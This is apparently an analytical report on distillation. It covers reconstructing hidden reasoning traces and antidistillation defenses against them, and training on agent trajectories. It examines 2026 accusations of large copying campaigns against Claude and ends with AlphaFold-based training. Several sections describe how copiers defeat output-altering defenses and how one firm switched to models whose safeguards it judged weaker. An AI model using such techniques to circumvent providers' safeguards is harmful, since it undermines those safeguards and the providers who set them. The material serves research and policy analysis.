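| Reinforcement learning only | None | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| After distillation | Full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| After distillation | Expanded summaries | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | Full traces | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
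| After reinforcement learning | Expanded summaries | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| After a second round of both | Full traces | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
| After a second round of both | Expanded summaries | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 |

On the competition problems, full traces put the student two to three points ahead after distillation, but reinforcement learning removed that lead. Javaheri and colleagues base their main conclusion on these problems because a competitor would mostly want help with hard ones. On grade-school math, however, full traces were still 12 points better after the first round, and the student that learned from expanded summaries did worse than one without distillation. A second round on harder questions fixed this but opened a gap of about two points on the competition problems.

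Two further tests showed that the gain on competition problems came from combining the summary with the expansion. A student trained on the bare summaries did no better after reinforcement learning than one trained without any distillation. Neither did a student trained on solutions that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote without seeing the summaries.

### Why reinforcement learning narrows the gap

Distillation and reinforcement learning change a student in different ways. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text amounts to reducing

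$$\sum_x p_t(x)\log\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

where $p_t(x)$ and $p_s(x)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a response $x$. The sum is large if the teacher often writes something that the student would almost never write. Training therefore pushes the student to give some probability to everything the teacher does. The student can then solve more problems at least occasionally, but some of the probability also ends up on wrong answers.

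Reinforcement learning can then make occasional successes reliable, but it needs some successes to start with. Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern when they gave models up to 128 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning did more to raise the success rate on a single attempt, while distillation did more to raise the share of problems solved at least once.

Suppose that training compares eight attempts at each problem and learns nothing if all eight fail. These illustrative numbers show how often a student would have something to learn from:

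| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in eight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |

A student with a 0.1% success rate hardly learns from reinforcement learning. If distilling full traces raises that rate to 10% and distilling expanded summaries raises it only to 5%, the second student does clearly worse in a test right after distillation. But both rates are high enough for reinforcement learning to work, and each improvement makes further successes more likely, so with enough training the two students can reach about the same level. A reconstructed trace therefore doesn't have to be very good, as long as it lets the student solve some problems it otherwise couldn't.

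### Summaries from Claude, GPT and Gemini

Javaheri and colleagues repeated the experiment with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They could compare the results with full traces for the Claude and GPT models, because customers could read the encrypted traces returned with answers until providers changed their systems. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on expanded summaries did about as well on the competition problems as those trained on full traces. On grade-school math, expanded summaries worked less well than full traces for GPT-5 mini but better for Claude.

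The open model taught the student at least as well as the closed ones did. After distillation on full traces and reinforcement learning, the student averaged 30.5% with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as its teacher, 29.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28.8% with GPT-5 mini. A competitor with this student would have gained nothing by buying access to Claude or GPT. A larger student might have learned more from them, since a model with 3 billion parameters may be too small to benefit from a stronger teacher.

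All the students that went through both stages had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tests were in math. The evidence on summaries comes from only one student model. Qwen2.5 models scored the same after reinforcement learning whether or not they had been distilled first, so they couldn't be used to compare full traces with summaries. Two other small models, Gemma-2B and Falcon3-3B, were too weak for the method to work. Javaheri and colleagues expect summaries of longer tasks, such as agentic coding, to leak in a similar way, but they didn't test this.

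### Traces that teach badly

A provider could also leave the reasoning trace visible but make it harmful to train on. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed choosing each token so that the trace still leads the teacher model to the right answer but degrades a student model trained on it.

The provider doesn't know which student a competitor will use, so it tests on a small model of its own, called the proxy. Let $\ell(\theta_P)$ be the proxy's loss on a set of problems, where $\theta_P$ stands for its parameters and a higher loss means worse performance. Fine-tuning on a token $v$ moves the parameters in the direction that makes $v$ more likely. For a small step, the effect on the loss is proportional to

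$$\left\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla \log p(v;\theta_P)\right\rangle$$

A positive value means that learning to write $v$ would make the proxy worse at the problems.

Calculating this separately for each of 100,000 possible tokens would take far too long. But the same quantity also measures how much more likely $v$ becomes when the proxy's parameters move in the direction that makes it worse. The provider can therefore prepare two copies of the proxy in advance, one slightly worse and one slightly better, and compare their probabilities for all tokens at once:

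$$\hat\Delta(v)=\frac{\log p(v;\theta_P+\epsilon\nabla\ell)-\log p(v;\theta_P-\epsilon\nabla\ell)}{2\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number. Tokens that the worse copy favors get a positive value. The teacher then draws its next token with probability

$$p'(v)\ \propto\ \exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(v)\right)$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's normal probability, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. With $\lambda=0$, this is ordinary sampling.

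For example, suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the temperature is 1, and the tokens' $\lambda\hat\Delta$ values are −0.5, +0.5 and 0. The new probabilities are 38%, 52% and 10%. The teacher is now most likely to write the second token, which was already plausible, because it would do the student more harm.

In the tests by Savani and colleagues, the student could lose much more accuracy than the teacher. On grade-school math, lowering the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% cut the student's from 65% to 56%. On a test of general knowledge, a teacher that normally scored 72% lost about four points, and the student scored as low as 40% instead of 52%. Raising the temperature until the teacher lost the same amount left the student's score almost unchanged, so random noise alone didn't explain the damage. Running two copies of the proxy roughly doubled the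 computation needed to generate text, though a smaller proxy would reduce this.

### Damage that users can see

Stronger settings make the text visibly strange. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical sentences, nonsensical tokens and loops of repeated words. Javaheri and colleagues give an example problem in which two burgers and a soda cost $2.10 and a burger and two sodas cost $2.40, so a soda costs 90 cents. At a high setting, the teacher model first priced the burger at 150 cents and the soda at 60, later arrived at 45, and ended by repeating instructions from its prompt.

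Several newer methods try to preserve more of the trace's value to readers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* makes the changes harder to detect by using research on which sentences matter most to a model's reasoning. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the finished trace instead of interfering with each token. It builds on the observation that traces contain a lot of self-talk, which tells readers little but is hard for student models to predict. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also aims to keep the reasoning fluent while making it less useful for training.

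However, a competitor can ignore an altered trace, because reconstruction needs only a correct answer. Showing an altered trace is therefore no better protection against reconstruction than hiding the trace.

### Cleaning up altered traces

Defenses of this kind look stronger when tested against a naive competitor. In the original tests of antidistillation sampling, the student trained on each altered trace as received. Libon and colleagues repeated the setup with a few simple improvements.

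They began by deleting the repeated passages, which requires no extra queries and no knowledge of the defense. Before this, students had scored below an untrained model at the stronger settings they studied, so the traces seemed useless. After the deletions, students beat the untrained model at every setting that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy on grade-school math.

Libon and colleagues then let the competitor ask a question again if the answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the defense's three weakest settings. Ordinary customers would also have to retry. If a defense lowers the teacher's accuracy to 70%, a customer who needs a right answer has to ask at least 1.4 times on average, and a provider can't easily allow retries for customers but deny them to competitors. When the competitor got only as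 many retries as a customer would need, the student recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy at the stronger settings too.

Some APIs let customers write the beginning of the model's response. Supplying a single ordinary word this way raised the student's accuracy by about five more points, probably because it made the rest of the trace less noisy. Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek's API still offered it when Libon and colleagues wrote their paper.

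*The Distillation Game* treats the problem as a contest between a teacher model, whose output is designed to teach as little as possible while staying useful, and a student model, which responds by giving more weight to the traces it can learn most from. Students that did this scored roughly 50% higher than students that weighted all traces equally, so a score of 30% would rise to about 45%.

The same paper proposes a faster defense, which combines the teacher's probabilities with those of a small proxy student. It suppresses text that is much more likely under the teacher than under the student, because a student has most to learn from such text. On grade-school math, generating text took about 1.6 times as long as usual, compared with 2.9 times for the strongest existing defense. When the student was trained on well-chosen traces, the slower defense lost much of its apparent advantage.

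### Altered traces after reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the damage from antidistillation sampling lasts. They tested a small Qwen student at three settings and Llama-3.2-3B at the two milder ones. The settings lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. The table gives each student's average score in percent on three sets of math problems.

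| Traces | Qwen 0.5B, after distillation | Qwen 0.5B, after reinforcement learning | Llama 3B, after distillation | Llama 3B, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.3 | – | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Teacher 10% worse | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Teacher 30% worse | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Teacher 86% worse | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

For the Qwen student, reinforcement learning reversed the defense's damage at every setting except the strongest, which left the teacher almost useless. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that tests without reinforcement learning can give a false sense of security. But unaltered traces gave this student only 0.3 points more than reinforcement learning alone, so there was little gain for the defense to prevent.

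The Llama student benefited more from distillation, and the defense worked better. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on unaltered traces scored 3.6 points higher than it would have without distillation, while the one trained on altered traces scored lower than it would have without distillation. Javaheri and colleagues mention this result only in an appendix, where they suggest that the student may simply have had a worse teacher.

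In either case, the provider had to give up at least 10% of the teacher's accuracy, because milder settings than those in the table did no clear damage to the Llama student. Savani and colleagues had reported a much better tradeoff, in which the student's score fell nine points and the teacher's fell one. The two experiments used different models and problems, and a provider couldn't know in advance which result its own product would resemble. Few companies would sell a model that is 10% less accurate to make it harder to copy.

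### What a provider can leave out

Libon and colleagues cite one case in which a provider seems to have altered its output to make copying harder. In March 2026, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, revealed that the API could insert fake tool definitions into some sessions and that Claude Code summarizes the reasoning between tool calls. No published test measures how much either practice hinders a competitor.

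Javaheri and colleagues doubt that changing individual responses can do much to prevent copying, because customers and competitors want the same information. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all of its steps, and so does a competitor that wants to train a model to write proofs. A provider that leaves out steps makes the product worse for both. Javaheri and colleagues think looking for patterns across many requests would be more effective, although this is difficult when a competitor spreads its requests over many accounts.

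The answers in these experiments were mostly worked solutions, like the algebra for the vector problem. A provider could return only the result, $k=-1/3$, which would give a reconstruction model much less to work from. But a competitor could still use the result as an answer key for its own reinforcement learning, and many customers wouldn't accept a result they couldn't check.

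## Agent products: the campaigns against Claude

An AI agent does a job in many steps instead of answering at once. To fix a bug, a coding agent might find the faulty function, write a script that reproduces the bug, edit a file, run the tests and correct the edit when a test fails. Competitors can use the record of these steps, called an agent trajectory, to train another model to do the same kind of work. In 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of collecting Claude's output, much of it from agent work. Open experiments show that a few thousand trajectories can greatly improve a weak model, but nobody has published a measurement of how much the accused companies gained.

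### What an agent shows its user

How much of an agent's work a customer sees depends mostly on where its tools run. When someone uses Claude Code on their own computer, the model stays on Anthropic's servers. To read a file or run a test, the model sends a command, the customer's computer runs it, and the output goes back to the model. The provider can hide or summarize the reasoning between these steps, but it can't hide the commands or their output from the customer, because the commands run on the customer's computer. An agent whose tools run on the provider's servers can do the same job and return only a patch, which lists the lines of code to add and delete.

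| | Agent on the customer's machine | Agent that returns only the finished job |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning between steps | Often a summary | None |
| Commands and their results | All | None |
| Edits | All, including abandoned ones | Final version only |
| Can the customer test the result? | Yes | Yes |

The trajectory is also much longer than the patch. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. The human-written fixes for their tasks changed about 70 lines on average, or perhaps 700 tokens. A patch also leaves out the agent's failed attempts and how it recovered from them, and such self-corrections seemed to be a valuable part of reasoning traces.

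A provider can't easily sell only finished jobs, because many programmers want to watch an agent work and interrupt it, and some don't want to upload their code.

### Experiments with a few thousand trajectories

Most research on coding agents uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in popular Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets the report and the code, and it succeeds if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

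Pan and colleagues built 2,438 practice tasks of the same kind from 11 other projects and kept 491 successful agent trajectories. Fine-tuning on these raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 7.0% to 20.6%. The share of tasks on which the model got stuck, repeating the same action three times in a row, fell from 29.4% to 23.8%. Its score was still rising as the researchers added trajectories, and they stopped at 491 mainly because of the cost.

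The student couldn't yet replace its teachers as a source of training data. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of its own successful trajectories to the training set, its score on a related test fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. However, the successes and failures of both the student and its teachers were useful for training a second model to judge whether a trajectory had succeeded. When the student tried each problem 16 times and this judge picked the best attempt, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose to 32.0%.

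Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, made practice tasks much more cheaply by putting bugs into working code, which produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at some of these tasks and succeeded in 36%. Yang and colleagues kept 5,016 of the successful attempts. They kept no more than three for any task because too many solutions to easy tasks made the model trained on them worse. Training on these attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 6.8% to 40.2%, compared with 58.2% for Claude.

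SWE-Fixer, a model trained on finished fixes, offers a rough comparison. It has 72 billion parameters and scored 32.8% after training on about 110,000 real problems, without working copies of the software to test in. The smaller model scored higher with a twentieth as many examples, although the two systems also used different base models and software.

### A newer student gains less from Claude

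The large gain in *SWE-smith* depended partly on starting with a student model that could barely work as an agent. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3-32B, a newer model of the same size, on the *SWE-smith* data, and its score rose from 24.4% to 25.6%. Shen and colleagues suspect that Yang and colleagues had unintentionally tuned their method to the older Qwen model. Training on trajectories from the same Claude model, but with tasks made in a different way, raised the score to 30.0%.

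Shen and colleagues mostly used GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu as teachers, because anyone can run them and read their full reasoning. Their best student was trained on about 25,000 trajectories and scored 49.5%, or 54.2% with a longer context window. They estimate that $2,000 was enough to beat earlier agents whose code and data were fully public, and $9,000 to match a strong open-weight model.

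For $1,300, they could also specialize a student in one project. After training on 8,000 trajectories about Django, a web framework, the student solved 52.2% of the Django problems and its teacher solved 51.2%. The difference is within the noise, but the result shows how little data a competitor may need to match a teacher on one narrow kind of work.

The student didn't need correct examples either. Shen and colleagues grouped the teacher's trajectories by how much each patch overlapped with a reference patch, and trained a separate student on each group. Students trained on trajectories whose patches shared no lines with the reference did about as well as those trained on complete matches. The researchers think a student can learn from even a failed attempt how to navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit.

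Removing the reasoning had a much larger effect. A student trained on 4,200 full trajectories scored 41.0%, while one trained on the same trajectories reduced to their tool calls scored 23.0%, slightly below the untrained model. If this result holds generally, a provider can remove most of a trajectory's value by hiding the reasoning between steps, even on the customer's machine. But the result comes from one training run, and the earlier experiment with web agents found a much smaller loss from removing the reasoning. Shen and colleagues also didn't try to reconstruct the missing reasoning, an approach that worked fairly well for math.

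### The best agent was the worst teacher

In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), training on 100,000 trajectories from GLM 4.7 raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 29.1% to 54.0%. (The starting score differs from the one in *SERA* because the two teams ran the model with different software.) The model's average across seven agent tests, including finance and medical record tasks, rose from 22.8% to 44.8%.

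Raoof and colleagues also compared teachers directly by training a smaller student, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 trajectories from each of five models. The table gives the student's percentage scores on 100 of the SWE-bench Verified problems and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of varied command-line tasks.

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 3.8 |
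| GLM 4.6 | 26.0 | 6.4 |
| GLM 4.7 | 28.0 | 8.6 |
| GLM 5 | 33.0 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 8.2 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on these tests but the weakest teacher. With Kimi K2.5 as the substitute, the imitable signal in its trajectories was −11.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, so an academic group that paid for them would have done better with a free model. Its hidden reasoning may partly explain this, though Raoof and colleagues didn't test that.

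The developers of the free models can't make the same substitution. When Moonshot, which makes Kimi, trains its next model, its best free teacher may be its own last one, so a stronger closed model could be worth much more to it than to a university. Anthropic accuses both Moonshot and Zhipu, which makes GLM, of training on Claude. If the accusations are true, some of what students now learn from these open-weight teachers may have come from Claude.

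Trajectories also make reinforcement learning possible. Qwen3-8B almost never succeeded at these tasks, so reinforcement learning alone had few successes to reinforce and left it at 1.0% on the 100 SWE-bench problems. Reinforcement learning raised a version first trained on GLM trajectories from 23.7% to 35.7%. A competitor may therefore need a teacher model only for the training that comes before reinforcement learning.

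*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) went further, using fine-tuning on distilled trajectories to raise a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 22.0% to 64.0%, compared with 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some academics still use closed models as teachers. *SWE-Next* (2026), for example, used 3,700 trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.

### The February accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

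According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted agent skills. Both collected examples of coding and tool use, and Moonshot also collected examples of data analysis, image understanding and operating a computer through its screen. DeepSeek's smaller campaign included reasoning tasks and the grading described earlier. DeepSeek also asked Claude to replace politically sensitive questions with ones that would get past censors, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics.

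Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and later checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

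That switch is some of the better evidence that the newest model's output was valuable to MiniMax, which would have had no reason to hurry if it had been satisfied with the old one. It doesn't show how much MiniMax's own model improved.

### The campaigns grow

In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of a larger campaign of nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

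In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported higher numbers again. It covered seven companies over different periods, so the counts in the table don't show which copied the most per day.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
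| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |
| MiniMax | – | No figure |
| SenseTime | – | No figure |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. It targeted Claude's reasoning on software engineering and other long agent tasks, and Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Zhipu had Claude judge its models' answers, clean up training data, and write practice tasks with solutions and tests.

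Some companies also used Claude for engineering and research. Alibaba used it to build reinforcement learning environments and research model design, and SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and run the training. A company gains from this help even if it never trains on Claude's text, so hiding Claude's reasoning doesn't prevent these gains.

Zhipu also tried to copy cybersecurity skills from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. If Anthropic's account is right, restricting Fable worked only until Zhipu found less restricted models. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which it doesn't sell to the general public.

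### Other people's conversations with Claude

Good prompts are scarce, and a company's own users write many of them. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least part of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of coding tools such as Claude Code.

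Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their sessions through Claude. Most of the replaying began near the end of a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial partly to collect prompts.

These users often did not know that their data was going to an American company. One, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a single person's movements. Another exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

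A company can also buy other people's conversations with Claude. Resellers offer Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't, and some keep copies of what their customers send and receive. SenseTime's training data included transcripts bought from such resellers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect training data.

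Resale weakens a provider's control much as the published chats on ShareGPT did. Anthropic can ban a reseller, but it can't recall the transcripts. The buyer doesn't choose the questions, but a working programmer's sessions cover useful tasks, and the buyer can train on them without any contact with Anthropic.

### The US advisory, OpenAI and Google

On September 8, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI) and StepFun, which wasn't on Anthropic's list. It said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware. It also said they saved money by buying premium subscriptions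 in bulk and sharing them among developers.

The advisory calls distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy, but its account of DeepSeek gives some reason for caution about that claim. It says DeepSeek distilled 12 American models, including Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of those three came out, so they could have contributed only to later versions, which the advisory doesn't distinguish from earlier ones. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away.

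The agencies advised American companies to look for unusual usage, share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Such altered answers would resemble the altered reasoning traces that Libon and colleagues largely cleaned up.

Anthropic notes that OpenAI has also drawn attention to copying since early 2025 and that Google published a report on it in 2026. The advisory says that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and that MiniMax used Gemini models to improve M2. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies give exchange counts for OpenAI or Google, so we can't tell whether Claude was the main target or just has the most detailed public record.

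### How good is the evidence that copying took place?

Anthropic is in a good position to count the requests that reach its servers, but identifying who sent them is harder. Some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same resellers. Anthropic normally cannot see what happens to Claude's answers afterwards, although companies that had Claude write their training software may have revealed a good deal about how they used the answers.

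The Washington think tank SCSP is sympathetic to the accusations, but its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* labels Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser who wants sanctions on companies that copy by fraud, also notes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) that the evidence so far comes from the accusers' own investigations. He wants a US government body to develop the ability to check it.

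A Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called the advisory groundless, said American companies distill models too, and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The quoted remarks don't address the fake accounts or the forwarded requests. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. Both articles appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

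DeepSeek said more specifically in its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in 2025, that it hadn't deliberately collected the OpenAI answers in its training data. The US advisory contradicts this by describing an organized campaign that supplied training data for R1. The paper was published too early to show what DeepSeek did in 2026.

### How much did the copies gain?

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can give "significant uplift" in agent work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. In its September disclosure, Anthropic doesn't say which student model it trained, how many exchanges it used or what the model scored.

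The open experiments make the claim plausible. If an exchange is one request and one response, a trajectory contains one exchange per turn, or about 19 in *SWE-Gym*. The 5,016 trajectories in *SWE-smith* would then be about 95,000 exchanges. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would make about 680,000 trajectories, and Alibaba's 151 million would make about 8 million, or 80 times as many as *OpenThoughts-Agent* used. These figures are rough, because newer agents often take more turns and many of the exchanges weren't agent work.

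The cost was probably modest for companies of this size. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the output would cost about $7.6 million at GPT-6 Astra's API price. Agents also read a lot of text, which would raise the cost, while subscriptions and stolen payment details would lower it.

But the experiments don't show what millions of trajectories do for a strong model. The student models had at most 32 billion parameters and started with low scores, and the newer Qwen model gained far less from Claude 3.7 than the older one did. Shen and colleagues note that a student seldom gets much better than its teacher, so a company near the frontier eventually needs reinforcement learning. The accused companies already had good agents. Claude's output might have saved them months of work on practice tasks and training data, or it might have added little to what they would have built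 anyway.

There is also good evidence that they do original work. Fedasiuk credits R1's efficiency mainly to a new approach to reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot itself developed its method for coordinating groups of agents. He concludes that ending the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Since he argues for punishing these companies, he has little reason to play down what they took.

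A similar dispute followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. China said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) complained of a lack of evidence and pointed to the model's technical innovations.

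Innovations in a model's design don't rule out copied training data, and Chinese companies disclose much less about their data than about their designs. Raoof and colleagues point out that the paper on DeepSeek's V4 model has more than 50 pages on the model's design and training but only two paragraphs on its training data. DeepSeek could answer part of the accusation by publishing more about its data, though few American companies describe theirs in detail either.

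Most of those making estimates have something to gain from them. In February, Anthropic argued that the accused companies' fast progress shouldn't count as evidence against export controls on chips, because much of that progress depended on American models. The argument is stronger if distillation matters a lot. The Chinese government has the opposite interest, and the US agencies were supporting an administration that had already threatened sanctions.

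The campaigns probably saved these companies time in developing agent skills, but the published evidence falls well short of showing that distillation is the core of their development.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Benchmarks show how close the United States and China are, but they can't separate copied ability from original work. SCSP read approximate figures from a chart of Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 tests. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and had grown to 9 by November 2025. A later comparison put Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158.

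Estimates of China's AI gap with the US from late 2026 vary widely. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3%, the smallest on record. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a Mozilla estimate of four months, which matches Epoch AI's average from May. Raschka's count for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December was about three months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

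The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. According to the Chinese commentator 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October to include more real software engineering, scientific research and private questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one, with 47 points compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

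A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is therefore that the best Chinese models are three to nine months behind. The gap is probably close to three months on familiar public tests and larger on long agent tasks, even though the campaigns mostly targeted agent skills.

The revised index makes it hard to measure how the gap changed after the crackdown. A widening gap might suggest that the Chinese companies had depended on copying, but chip shortages would have the same effect. 祁 suggests another cause, that American companies now use their own best models to speed up their research.

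## Protein structures and drug candidates

Companies that release only finished results, such as predicted protein structures or drug candidates, differ greatly in how many they release. Google DeepMind has released over 200 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, and other developers have trained models on millions of them. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, designs drugs with a system it keeps secret. The public will see only a handful of its molecules each year, far too few to train a similar system.

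### Learning from AlphaFold 2's predictions

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow, and after decades of work the main public archive, the Protein Data Bank, holds only a few hundred thousand structures. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind's free database of these predictions held 907,578 structures in January 2022, according to *AlphaFold Distillation for Protein Design* (2022), and grew to over 200 million that July.

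Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and parameters under licenses that allow commercial use, so anyone could run the model and make more predictions.

In April 2022, Hsu, Verkuil and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Learning inverse folding from millions of predicted structures*. Their model, ESM-IF1, does the reverse of AlphaFold. It takes the shape of a protein's backbone and proposes an amino acid sequence that would fold into it, which is useful for designing new proteins. They had 16,153 experimental structures to train on, so they ran AlphaFold 2 on 12 million natural sequences to get more.

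The table gives the percentage of positions at which each model proposed the same amino acid as the natural protein. Guessing from amino acid frequencies gets 9.5%. Even a perfect model wouldn't reach 100%, because many sequences fold into nearly the same shape.

| Model | Parameters | Experimental structures only | With predicted structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVP-GNN | 1 million | 42.2 | 38.6 |
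| GVP-GNN-large | 21 million | 39.2 | 50.8 |
| GVP-Transformer (ESM-IF1) | 142 million | 38.3 | 51.6 |

The large models did poorly when trained only on experimental structures because there were too few to prevent overfitting. The small model got worse with the extra data, much as very small language models can fail to learn from a strong teacher. A competitor would use whichever model suited its data, so the fair comparison is between the best result with predicted structures, 51.6%, and the best without them, 42.2%. By that measure, a competitor would gain 9.4 points from training on the predicted structures.

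AlphaFold's mistakes did less harm here than a teacher's mistakes usually do. In ordinary distillation, the student learns to repeat the teacher's mistakes. ESM-IF1 instead took AlphaFold's structures as input and learned to predict the natural sequences, which were always right. Hsu and colleagues also hid the roughly one quarter of coordinates where AlphaFold's confidence was lower.

A much smaller set of structures may be enough. *Reinforcement learning on structure-conditioned categorical diffusion for protein inverse folding* (2024) used 100,000 structures from the AlphaFold database. Its model had a thirtieth as many parameters as ESM-IF1, but performed nearly as well and beat it on one test.

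A predicted structure is less useful for training than an experimental one, though. *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025) paired experimental and predicted structures of the same proteins and trained models on one kind or the other. The two versions of each protein looked very similar, but the models trained only on predictions did markedly worse, apparently because the predictions contain small systematic errors that a model learns. ESM-IF1's training data always included some experimental structures, which may have protected it from this problem.

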